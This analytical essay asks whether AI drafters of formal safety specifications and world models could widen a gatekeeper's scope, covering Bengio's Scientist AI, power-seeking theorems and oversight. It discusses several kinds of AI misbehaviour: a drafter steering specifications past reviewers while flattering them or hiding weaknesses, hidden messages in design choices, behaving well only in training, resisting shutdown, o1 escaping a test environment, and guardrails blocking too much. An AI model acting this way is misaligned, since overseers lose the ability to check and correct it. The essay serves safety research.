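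A comparison shows which words and numbers have changed, but not always what the change does. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm that illustrates the problem. Each outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, and the model contains a default utility d, the level that is normal in the situation. An action that leads to outcome o causes harm if:

u(o) < d, and u(o) < u(o′) for some outcome o′ that a different action would have caused instead

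Suppose a household's utility is 0.2 with no heating, 0.6 with a higher electricity bill and 0.9 with normal service. If d is 0.5, only the loss of heating can count as harm. If a drafter raises d to 0.7, an avoidable increase in the bill counts too. The specification's wording is unchanged, and it still requires the chance of harming a household to stay below 1%, but the gatekeeper's scope now includes electricity bills. The only sign of this is the new value of d in the world model, which a reviewer who knows what d does can spot but one who reads only the specification will miss.

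Large edits cause the opposite problem, because a change in meaning is easy to miss among many rewritten clauses. Dalrymple notes that people's stated preferences would need adapting whenever the underlying model changed. If a drafter replaced "demand" with separate variables for homes and factories, every clause that mentions demand would need rewriting. Most of the new clauses would mean the same as the old ones, but one might have a wider meaning.

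### Bounded specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues exclude goals with no upper limit from safety specifications. Formally, a specification assigns each combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. They want full satisfaction to be possible because that relieves the pressure to optimise. A controller told to make a grid as reliable as possible could always do more, perhaps by hoarding spare parts or discouraging people from using electricity, whereas one that must keep the chance of a blackout below one in 10,000 can stop once it meets that limit. Drexler's limits on time and budget have a similar purpose.

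This is a good reason to expect restraint from the system that makes plans, but a much weaker reason to expect it from the drafter, which writes the limits and doesn't have to meet them. A specification with 50 clauses can be as bounded as one with a single clause, so a drafter can keep adding clauses without breaking the rule.

A bounded specification can also have an enormous scope. In his 2022 post, Dalrymple hoped for a formal property that would limit some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to live at least as well as before. That requirement is bounded because it can be fully satisfied, but a gatekeeper would need a model of the world economy to enforce it.

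The drafter's task has no such clear stopping point. The design requires the world model to cover every relevant effect, and a diligent drafter can usually think of one more. The drafter can choose to stop by over-approximating. The people in charge could also treat drafting as one of Drexler's bounded tasks, with a fixed list of outcomes and a deadline, which would fit the view well. But they would have to add those limits themselves, because the bound on the specification doesn't limit the drafting.

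### The exchange with Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

Ammann directed her reply to critics mainly at Hatfield-Dodds and at Andrew Dickson, who had argued in an essay that formal verification has severe limits as a route to AI safety. She disagrees with them mostly about whether the design can work, but the arguments on both sides are also relevant to how much a drafter controls.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof about a world model doesn't solve the safety problem and has only "moved it around a bit", because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and why. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that the onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't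 stop the computer.

Ammann agrees that the guarantee concerns a model, but replies that a sound over-approximation is enough. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. She cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that this approximation had no certified limit on its error, so the robot is evidence for useful models more than for guarantees.

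Her other answer is run-time monitoring, in which a monitor compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a more cautious backup system if they diverge.

In a brief reply under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. He liked the idea of monitoring but thought it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That objection seems hasty, because a guarantee that depends on a model gives people good reason to keep testing the model. On feasibility, he asked for a demonstration project instead of more argument, and the exchange ended there. One commenter thought it unfair to expect compelling demonstrations less than a year after the position paper.

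The unsettled question about over-approximation matters for scope as well as safety. Over-approximation lets a drafter leave epidemics out of a grid model. If Hatfield-Dodds is right that it seldom gives useful results, drafters will have to model more causes explicitly, and the gatekeeper's scope will widen.

Monitoring can catch only some of a drafter's errors. If the drafter has underestimated demand, the error will eventually show up in the meter readings. But adding electricity bills to the list of harms would not change how well the readings match the predictions, because measurements cannot test a choice about what counts as harm.

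Dickson also argued that AI would mostly help with proofs, while many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. He thought that if only superintelligent AI could help with those, it would come too late. Ammann expected useful modelling assistants much sooner, and cited WorldCoder, an AI system that builds world models by writing code. The general pace of AI progress has since supported her view, and was also ARIA's reason for changing its plans in November 2025. But if AI does help with modelling and specification, the question of authorship becomes more pressing, because the audit has to cover everything that AI systems write.

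Ammann's critics say that no formal specification will capture what people mean by safety. She replies that most approaches to AI safety have this problem, and that a formal specification at least makes it visible to everyone. Neither side asks whether it matters if a person or an AI system wrote the specification. The battery company's own engineers could also have misjudged what the company wanted.

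Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates restrict the approach to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but invoke the dangers of powerful AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann's post had already offered a way to reconcile the two, which is to use a general process to produce many narrow gatekeepers that could together cover a great deal. Different engineers writing these gatekeepers would probably make different mistakes, but if the same AI model drafted all of them, a habit of adding one reasonable clause would affect every one. The people responsible for each gatekeeper might read and approve that clause, yet nobody would have decided on the combined effect.

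## The view that the drafter can be built without goals

Yoshua Bengio wants to address a drafter's habits in training, by building one that has no preferences about what happens in the world and so no reason to make a gatekeeper govern more of it. Dalrymple and Ammann instead allow that a drafter might have goals, and rely on people to reject drafts that serve those goals. Bengio calls his design Scientist AI, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

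Bengio and colleagues described Scientist AI in the same 2025 paper that traced agency to intelligence, action and goal-directedness. The design combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Together they would supply the harm estimates for the paper's proposed guardrail.

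Scientist AI would do most of a drafter's work. It would write the world model, and because it considers several readings of a safety rule at once, it would also affect what the safety specification means in practice. People would still name the harm to avoid and set the limit on its probability.

A lack of goals doesn't guarantee a small scope, though. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that Bengio's paper never explicitly defines the scope of its world model, which may include people's social and mental lives.

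### How the system learns theories

An AI system that learns to continue human text may pick up the writers' aims along with their facts. To prevent this, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling the data before training. If a brochure states that a cable can carry 400 amps, the data would record only that the manufacturer made this claim, and when. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would count as facts. Whether the cable can carry 400 amps would be a hypothesis, which the system would weigh against meter readings and everything else it has seen. The paper sets out what the labelling must achieve but does not yet give an algorithm for doing it.

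The system weighs theories by Bayes' rule:

P(theory, given the data) is proportional to P(theory) × P(data, given the theory)

The first factor is the prior, which is higher for theories with shorter descriptions. Each extra bit of description halves the prior, so a theory that needs 10 more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. The second factor is higher for theories under which the observed data were more likely. The result is the posterior, the probability of the theory after seeing the data.

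Suppose the battery company wants to know whether a charging plan will damage its line within a year. There are three theories about the joints in the cable:

| Theory | Prior | Probability of the meter readings | Product | Posterior | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All joints are sound | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.1% |
| Some joints are worn | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 4% |
| One joint is cracked | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 50% |

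The products add up to 0.20, and dividing each by 0.20 gives the posteriors. The average chance of damage, weighted by the posteriors, is about 3.2%. If the company tolerates up to 5%, the plan passes.

#### What generative flow networks contribute

Nobody could list every theory of a real electricity network, so the system needs a way to find the important ones. Bengio and colleagues propose generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which are neural networks that learn to generate objects with probabilities proportional to a score. Here the objects are theories, and the score is the product of the two factors in Bayes' rule. After training on the cable example, the GFlowNet would propose a cracked joint about one time in 20. This doesn't require calculating the sum of the products, which is 0.20 in this example but can have more terms than any computer could add in larger problems.

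Ordinary training methods often settle on a single good explanation. A drafter trained this way might always write a model in which the joints are sound and the chance of damage is 0.1%, and the company would never hear about the possible crack. A GFlowNet is meant to produce the less likely explanations as well.

A drafter without goals can still miss some theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the task to mapping a mountain range with only an altimeter, where height stands for the probability of a theory. The explorer learns the altitude only of the places it visits, so it can't rule out another mountain elsewhere. They would start the system with every existing scientific theory. That protects against overlooking something scientists have already proposed, but not against overlooking a cause of harm that nobody has thought of.

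As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields. In the 2026 version of the design, the Explainer suggests statements that might be relevant to a question, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. LawZero describes this as a creative generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. The Predictor can give a bad suggestion a low probability, but it can't evaluate a cause that the Explainer never suggests, so the world model's coverage depends largely on the Explainer.

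### How the cautious bound works

The 3.2% figure is an average, so it doesn't show the one in 20 chance that the plan is extremely dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, developed a more cautious estimate. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories of the world, where one member is right but nobody knows who. That member may be outvoted, but the true risk of harm can't exceed the highest estimate any member gives, so the committee could adopt that estimate. A single member with an absurd theory could then block everything, so the committee should ignore members whose theories the data have made very implausible.

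The method lists theories from the most to the least probable. It keeps the theory in position n if:

P(theory n) ≥ α × (P(theory 1) + P(theory 2) + … + P(theory n))

All the probabilities here are posteriors. The number α is a caution setting between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more theories. The estimate of harm is the highest that any remaining theory gives.

Applied to the charging plan, with a limit of 5%, the method gives:

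| Way of estimating harm | Theories that count | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | All three, by weight | 3.2% | Passes |
| α = 0.2 | Sound | 0.1% | Passes |
| α = 0.1 | Sound, worn | 4% | Passes |
| α = 0.05 | Sound, worn, cracked | 50% | Blocked |

The data and the theories are the same in every row, so the caution setting alone determines whether the plan goes ahead. No part of the system has a goal that favors either result.

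#### What the bound guarantees

Let p be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that people are willing to accept. If α is smaller than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any plan, however much data has arrived.

The proof relies on the fact that, although bad luck can lower the true theory's posterior, one divided by that posterior never rises on average. The chance of the posterior ever falling below δ × p is therefore at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it is also above α, so the true theory stays on the list and the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true one.

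In the cable example, the lowest prior is 0.2. To be 95% sure of the bound whichever theory is true, the company must set α below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. A value that low keeps the cracked joint on the list and blocks the plan. With α at 0.1, the company couldn't be even 50% sure.

Theories of anything complicated have much lower priors. A prior of 20 bits is about one in a million, so 95% confidence would require an α below about one in 20 million. The guardrail would then have to consider any theory with that share of the probability. More data would eliminate many of the false theories, but not those that explain the data as well as the true one.

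The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is among those considered, that harm is a yes-or-no event and that the system calculates the posteriors exactly. The 2024 paper has a simpler rule for data that are independent samples from an unchanging source. It selects the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, which is again the cracked joint, and uses that theory's harm probability of 50%. With enough data, this estimate is never too low, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data that takes. The theorem also wouldn't apply to a grid whose controller keeps learning, because the data wouldn't be independent.

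Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. An agent pulled levers for up to 25 turns and learned from the rewards, but any reward above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game. They played 10,000 games with each guardrail. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the simple average, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. Unlike the average, the bound is backed by a proof, but it offered no clear practical advantage in this small test.

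### How caution can widen a gatekeeper's scope

In the cable example, a smaller α makes the gatekeeper stricter without changing its scope, since it checks for damage to the line whatever α is. But Bengio and colleagues also want the system to be uncertain about what people mean by harm. They want it to reject a plan even if the plan is dangerous under only some readings of a safety rule, provided those readings are plausible enough.

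Suppose the company tells the system to avoid serious harm to customers. The system assigns a probability of 0.85 to the reading that this means only injuries, 0.12 to injuries and cold homes, and 0.03 to injuries, cold homes and higher bills. With α at 0.2, the gatekeeper checks only for injuries. At 0.1, it also checks for cold homes, and at 0.01 it checks for higher bills too. Lowering α has widened the gatekeeper's scope twice, although nobody at the company decided that it should cover heating or prices.

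This is rule-driven growth, and it comes from the same small α that makes the bound trustworthy. Measurements can't test what counts as harm, so only evidence about what the company meant, such as an answer to a direct question, could help. People could also fix the list of harms in advance and let the system be uncertain only about how the world works, but they would lose the protection against a bad definition.

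A wider scope can be an improvement. The 2024 paper describes two theories, one in which the data show when harm has occurred and another in which they show when someone has recorded harm as occurring. As long as the recording equipment works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probabilities don't change. A small enough α keeps both on the list. If the first theory also treats tampering with the equipment as harmful, the gatekeeper can block an agent's first attempt to do it. This extends the gatekeeper's scope to the equipment, which most people would welcome.

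Bengio and his co-authors list excessive caution among their open problems. Some simple theories might treat harmless actions as harmful and still fit any amount of data. They suggest that a human mentor could give the system evidence against such theories by demonstrating harmless behaviour. They haven't proved a limit on how much the guardrail would block unnecessarily.

### Predictions that influence what they predict

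A predictor can affect the world even if it never acts, because people read its predictions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, describes this problem for an AI system that people have confined to answering questions. If the system is clever enough, its answers might persuade them to give it more control.

Honest answers can have effects too. Suppose the system predicts a 70% chance of a power shortage this evening. Customers rush to charge their cars, which raises the chance of a shortage to 70%. If it had predicted 5%, they would have waited, and the chance would have been 5%. Both predictions would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the system gives. If it had any preference about shortages, it could act on that preference without making a false prediction.

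The 2025 paper suggests asking about a world where nobody sees the answer. The question then has one correct answer, and the system has no opportunity to influence the evening. But that answer may be wrong for the real evening, when customers do see it. A second copy of the system could check whether publishing the answer would cause harm.

In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates what would happen if the system published a given number, and ordinary code around it, called the Scaffold, decides what to publish. A published probability q should satisfy:

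q = the Predictor's estimate of the event, given that the system publishes q

For the shortage, both 5% and 70% satisfy this condition. The Scaffold must choose between them using explicit, auditable rules, and it may pick the answer with the lower risk of harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which explores how to break such ties without leaving any discretion, notes that this moves the problem of multiple answers from the Predictor to the Scaffold.

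The move is an improvement, because people can read a rule in the Scaffold but not a preference hidden in a neural network. The arrangement as a whole still has goals, though. A rule to prefer fewer shortages is a goal, and whoever writes the Scaffold chooses it. If an AI system drafts that code, people have to review it as carefully as they review the specification.

The training objective also doesn't constrain the system's answers to questions whose conditions have zero probability, such as a question that assumes a cable is both cut and carrying current. Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail reject these questions, along with very improbable ones where harm could result.

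### Goals that arise in training

A system trained only to predict could still develop a part that pursues its own goals, perhaps because planning helps it predict people who plan. There are general arguments that capable systems with almost any goal would seek influence, so a drafter with a hidden goal might have a reason to extend the gatekeeper's scope.

The 2025 paper gives two reasons to think the network is unlikely to develop a secret agenda. A theory of the world that includes such an agenda takes more bits to describe, which lowers its prior. Any computing power the network uses to pursue the agenda is also unavailable for prediction, so its accuracy should suffer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threat needs more research.

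In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues add the rule that no part of training may reward or select a predictor for the effects its answers have once people use them. This excludes reinforcement learning on real outcomes, as well as comparing saved versions of a predictor and keeping the one that did best in use. A later round of training can include what happened after deployment, but only as ordinary data to be explained.

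A company would have to follow the spirit of this rule in its business decisions as well as its code. If it kept whichever generation of predictor its customers liked best, it would again be selecting predictors for the consequences of their predictions.

The formal condition behind the rule is a kind of symmetry. If two futures were equally probable beforehand, swapping them should make no difference to the training. In one of the paper's examples, a point moves left or right along a line, and the published forecasts nudge it. A predictor with the same symmetry can't steer the point to a chosen place on the right, because it would have to pull equally hard towards the matching place on the left. But the condition rules out only preferences that break a symmetry, so the predictor could still hold the point in the centre.

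#### The bound on dangerous predictors

The 2026 paper proves a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The theorem compares predictors that have about the same training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any such group before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

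If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines long, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small.

Bengio and his co-authors expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10 to the power −20,000.

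They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence the figure could be enormously higher, because a predictor with a single misconception, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, might make all 10,000 errors at once. The argument for a small C is that nothing in training directly favours dangerous predictors. This is plausible, but no one has measured it. The paper acknowledges that neither number can be computed in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that R is small, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it.

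The theorem also offers little protection against scope growth. Under its definition, a predictor is dangerous if using it with the guardrail makes harm more likely than always withholding an answer would. A predictor that overestimated every risk would make the guardrail withhold everything, and so would count as safe. The training objective penalises overestimates, but only the paper's separate argument for accuracy addresses them. That argument assumes large amounts of data and computing power, and relies on premises about language that nobody has yet tested on a working system.

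The safety argument also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, groups of predictors that interact, or a prior or dataset that someone has designed to steer the results. People must still choose what counts as the harmful event, a choice that Bengio and his co-authors regard as a very difficult question of values.

#### What exists so far

The 2025 plan was to build guardrails in the short term by fine-tuning existing language models, but to build the full system from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may already have absorbed their goals. Research from LawZero gives another reason for caution about existing models. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance. The models could also learn from examples to distinguish a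 disturbance common in training from one that developers sometimes add during use. The researchers discuss whether a model might use such signals to work out when it is being trained, which could allow it to behave well only during training.

LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale. For now, a programme like ARIA's has to use general-purpose models as drafters, and those are trained in the way Bengio wants to avoid.

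### Would a preference for simplicity prevent hidden messages?

Dalrymple has also hoped that GFlowNets could make an untrusted AI system safer. In an online discussion, he considered the danger behind Ammann's demand for unique answers. A malicious system confined to a secure environment might hide harmful messages in its choice among engineering designs that all meet the specification.

He expected training with a GFlowNet objective to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. The objective penalises complicated designs, which leaves less room for messages in unnecessary detail. It also penalises a system that strongly favours some designs over others that are equally simple, and a system that picks at random among equally good designs can't send a message through its choice.

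A commenter doubted this because hidden messages are only one way for such a system to cause harm. It could also manipulate people by leaving information out, which needn't add any complexity. The commenter suspected that a penalty strong enough to guarantee safety would leave a system that does nothing useful, and thought the approach shouldn't be called "guaranteed". In practice, people who receive a single design also can't tell whether the system picked it at random.

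Dalrymple hoped to fund an experiment on the question by the end of 2025, modelled on research into "sleeper agents", models trained to hide bad behaviour until a particular cue appears. No results seem to have been published. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the strand of the programme that would have developed the confined system.

The commenter's point about omission applies even more strongly to a drafter. A preference for short descriptions discourages scope growth, because an extra variable or clause is kept only if it explains the data better. An epidemic would stay out of a grid model unless including it improved the predictions. But the same preference rewards a drafter for leaving things out. Leaving out the line's temperature, which let plan D through, also made the battery company's model simpler. If the line had never run hot while the company was collecting data, the shorter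 model would have fitted the readings just as well, and a drafter with this preference would have chosen it.

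## The view that a learned drafter brings expansion back

Scientist AI is unfinished, so for now the drafters will be general-purpose models, and nobody can show that those models have no goals. According to a long-standing argument in AI safety, a capable system with goals will tend to seek influence, almost whatever the goals are. If that is true of drafters, a gatekeeper's scope could grow because of its drafter's goals, even though its verifier has none.

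The original argument concerns AI systems that act in the world, not ones that write specifications for others to approve. Extending it to drafters requires several further inferences.

Omohundro has come closest to making the connection. In a reply to Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which Ammann also answered, he argued that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, so somebody will have to build formal models of them. If people don't, he expects powerful AI systems to do it, and then "we may have very little input into exactly what properties will be guaranteed". In another comment, he predicted that AI systems would do virtually all of these formal analyses.

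Omohundro meant the warning as a reason for people to start soon. It concerns a future in which people have left the job to AI, not one in which they review every draft. It doesn't depend on what the AI systems want, because whoever writes the properties decides what they cover. But concluding that a drafter would push for a wider scope does require a reason why it would prefer one.

### Why almost any goal might favour a wider scope

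Omohundro had suggested such a reason years earlier. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, he describes a robot that only wants to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also gather resources such as energy and computing power to help it play. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. He doubts that barriers would be enough, because the robot would treat them as problems to solve. For example, if its makers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build another system to make the changes.

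The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that some intermediate goals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A drafter's skill is therefore no evidence that it shares its users' goals.

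Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They define the power of an agent in state s as its average ability to achieve different goals from there:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over many reward functions

A reward function assigns a number to each state, and R(s) is the number for the current state, s. V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect to collect starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each later step counts compared with the one before. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent didn't choose where it started, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

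Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that can only stay where it is has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can choose between two states and remain in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two numbers. With three states, its power is 3/4. Shutdown is a state that an agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where an agent can enter such a state, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid that state and keep options open.

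A drafter gains options of this kind when it adds variables to the world model, because a specification can't refer to anything the model lacks. If the battery company's drafter adds household heating to the model today, it can propose a limit on cold homes next year. For most goals the drafter might have, that option has some use and little downside.

This step is an inference, and it is weaker for the specification than for the world model. A gatekeeper can only block plans. If the drafter wanted the company to use the battery heavily, it would do best to remove the line's temperature, which let plan D through. A drafter that favoured plan A would instead add clauses that the other plans fail. A drafter with goals has a reason to shape the set of permitted plans, and a narrower scope is sometimes the best way to do that.

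### How much the power-seeking theorems predict

Turner and colleagues' theorems describe optimal policies, and no real drafter is optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore look for a weaker condition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In their example, Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Suppose death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so dying is best. Swapping death's value with either fruit's makes survival best. Every set of values that makes dying best thus has two rearrangements that make survival best.

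The theorem covers many decision procedures that are far from optimal, and *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends this line of work to trained agents. But Turner and Tadepalli caution that a reward function may not describe what a trained network pursues. Rewards change the network during training, and the resulting network need not aim at reward.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful for the agent's goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Arguments for catastrophe assume that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument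 that they would.

This objection is strong against predictions of catastrophe but much weaker against scope growth. A drafter could add a reasonable clause without being willing to harm anyone, much as an employee might ask for a slightly larger budget. It might even expect the clause to help.

Thorstad's criticism of the counting method is more damaging. Counting rearranged reward functions is little help in understanding an agent with one particular reward function. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland has so many states that, by the theorem, most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent will notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike. In the second case, counting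 states is a poor guide to behaviour. Drafts have the same problem, because splitting "cold homes" into cold flats and cold houses gives a drafter more options on paper but hardly any more influence.

Other philosophers take intermediate positions. Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires create a bias towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of convergence against Gallow, concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

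Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis but proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power unless we know something about its goals. For example, it may be impossible to rank a world model that covers heating but not weather against one that covers weather but not heating. A model that covers both offers everything that either does, so adding to a model does at least rank above leaving it alone. Tarsney also finds convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A system that drafts for one battery has no such chance, though a model that drafted most of a country's gatekeepers would be closer to having one.

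### From tool to agent

All of this concerns agents, but a drafter looks more like a tool. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed "tool AI" in 2011, used Google Maps to explain the difference. Google Maps calculates the best route by some measure and displays it, and the driver may ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. A drafter that submits its text for approval is a tool in this sense.

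The essayist Gwern doubts that tool AIs will remain tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons. One is economic, since people want results more than advice and human approval is slow. If a human overseer takes up half the time of a trading decision, improving the software can at most double the speed. A company that spends half of each revision cycle on review would face the same limit and the same temptation to remove the reviewer.

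The other reason is that agents learn better. A system that chooses which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about each question should outperform one that learns passively from whatever it receives. A drafter could use these abilities to request extra readings from a suspicious meter or test a clause on past accidents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

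ARIA's plans have moved in this direction, from copilots to fleets of agents. Gwern's argument gives good reason to expect drafters that take many actions, but less reason to expect drafters with preferences about electricity grids, because an agent can work hard to finish a draft without caring what happens once somebody uses it.

#### Learned optimisers

Such preferences could come from training. Training is an optimiser, meaning a process that searches for whatever scores best by some standard. It adjusts a network until the network scores well. A second optimiser, called a learned optimiser, can arise inside the network, and its standard may differ from the one the developers chose. Gwern similarly argues that a very capable tool will contain planning processes, which might learn on their own that influence is useful.

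Dalrymple and colleagues take this danger seriously in the systems they want to check. They cite work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on systems that fail to adopt their intended goals, and on "deceptive alignment", in which a system recognises a test and behaves well only during it. The position paper presents these as reasons to put a gatekeeper around an AI system, but they are equally reasons to worry about an AI system that helps write the gatekeeper's terms.

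Networks can learn to optimise something. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, cites research by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues on transformers, the type of network used in most of these models. They reported that transformers can learn from examples in their input by gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. But a process that reduces errors on its input text isn't aimed at affecting a power grid, so this research doesn't show that learned optimisers have goals in the outside world.

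Simple game-playing agents give more direct evidence of unintended goals. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems learn from broader data. OpenAI's GPT-4o, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

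A good answer in conversation is limited evidence of what an agent will do over weeks of work. The example is also much easier than a drafter's situation, because a model that refuses to give people tumours has no comparable reason to refuse to add a limit on cold homes.

The table separates the published parts of the case from the inferences.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI systems help decide what a gatekeeper covers | Dalrymple and colleagues |
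| Training can produce goals that developers didn't intend | Dalrymple and colleagues; examples in Thorstad |
| Most goals give an agent some reason to seek power or keep options open | Omohundro, Bostrom, Turner and colleagues; disputed by Thorstad |
| Competition favours agents over tools | Gwern |
| A wider scope gives a drafter more power | Inference |
| A drafter with goals will therefore write wider drafts | Inference |
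| Enough of the additions pass review for the scope to keep growing | Inference |

### Four conditions for growth driven by a drafter's goals

The argument works only if four things are true of the drafter:

1. It prefers some outcomes to others after the gatekeeper goes into use.
2. It can foresee how a draft will affect those outcomes.
3. It has room to act on its preference in drafts that pass review.
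4. It keeps its influence from one draft to the next.

#### Preferences about what happens after deployment

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to a drafter only if the drafter has a final goal that extends into the future. Whether it has one probably depends on how developers score its work. If they compare each draft with an expert's version as soon as it is submitted, training doesn't directly reward the drafter for what happens over the following year. If they wait a year and reward it according to how few blackouts occurred, it is much more likely to develop a preference about blackouts.

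A drafter might also pick up preferences by imitation, which Bengio wants to prevent. Gwern was impressed by how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after being trained only to predict text.

A drafter whose only goal is to get reviewers to approve its current draft doesn't meet the condition. It may flatter the reviewers or hide the draft's weaknesses, but its goal doesn't depend on which plans the gatekeeper later blocks.

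#### Foresight

Omohundro assumes that a system has at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions. For most AI systems this is an extra requirement, but a drafter needs much the same ability to do its job. The battery company's drafter builds the model that predicts what each plan will do. If it can also run the verifier, it needs only 20 checks to find out which of the five plans would pass under each of the four drafts.

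Foresight is harder when the drafter doesn't know which plans will be proposed. A separate system could propose the plans later without showing them to the drafter. The drafter could still guess that a limit on cold homes will count against heavy use of the battery in winter, so the separation would only make its predictions less precise.

#### Room within acceptable drafts

How much room a drafter has depends on how much the request leaves open and on how closely the reviewers read.

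Review also prevents the drafter from adding a clause that gives it control of the electricity industry, so it has to choose additions that somebody could defend on other grounds. This limits how quickly the scope can grow, but it also makes a drafter with its own goals look very much like a conscientious one, because both would propose the limit on cold homes and give the same reasons.

#### Influence that lasts

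One draft can make a gatekeeper's scope too wide, but growth takes a series of drafts. Bostrom's discussion of software agents suggests that an AI system could pursue a goal over such a series even if it starts each session with no memory of the last. Such agents can copy themselves and change bodies, so it may make more sense to identify them by their final values, as "teleological threads", than by their memories. Two copies of a model with the same preferences would work toward the same outcomes without communicating.

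The text also lasts. Suppose a specification covers ten outcomes and the company revises it every month. Each time, the drafter proposes one more outcome, and the reviewers accept a quarter of the proposals. After five years the specification covers about 25 outcomes, provided nobody removes any. If the company switched to another company's model, the original drafter would stop proposing outcomes, but its clauses would remain.

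A drafter could also make itself harder to replace. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong considers a tool whose task is to find the best plan within its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources and may be the best of them, so the best plan may well be to use it as an agent. By the same reasoning, a drafter looking for the best way to keep a world model accurate might recommend that an AI system like itself revise the model every week. That could be good advice, but it would also secure the drafter's influence.

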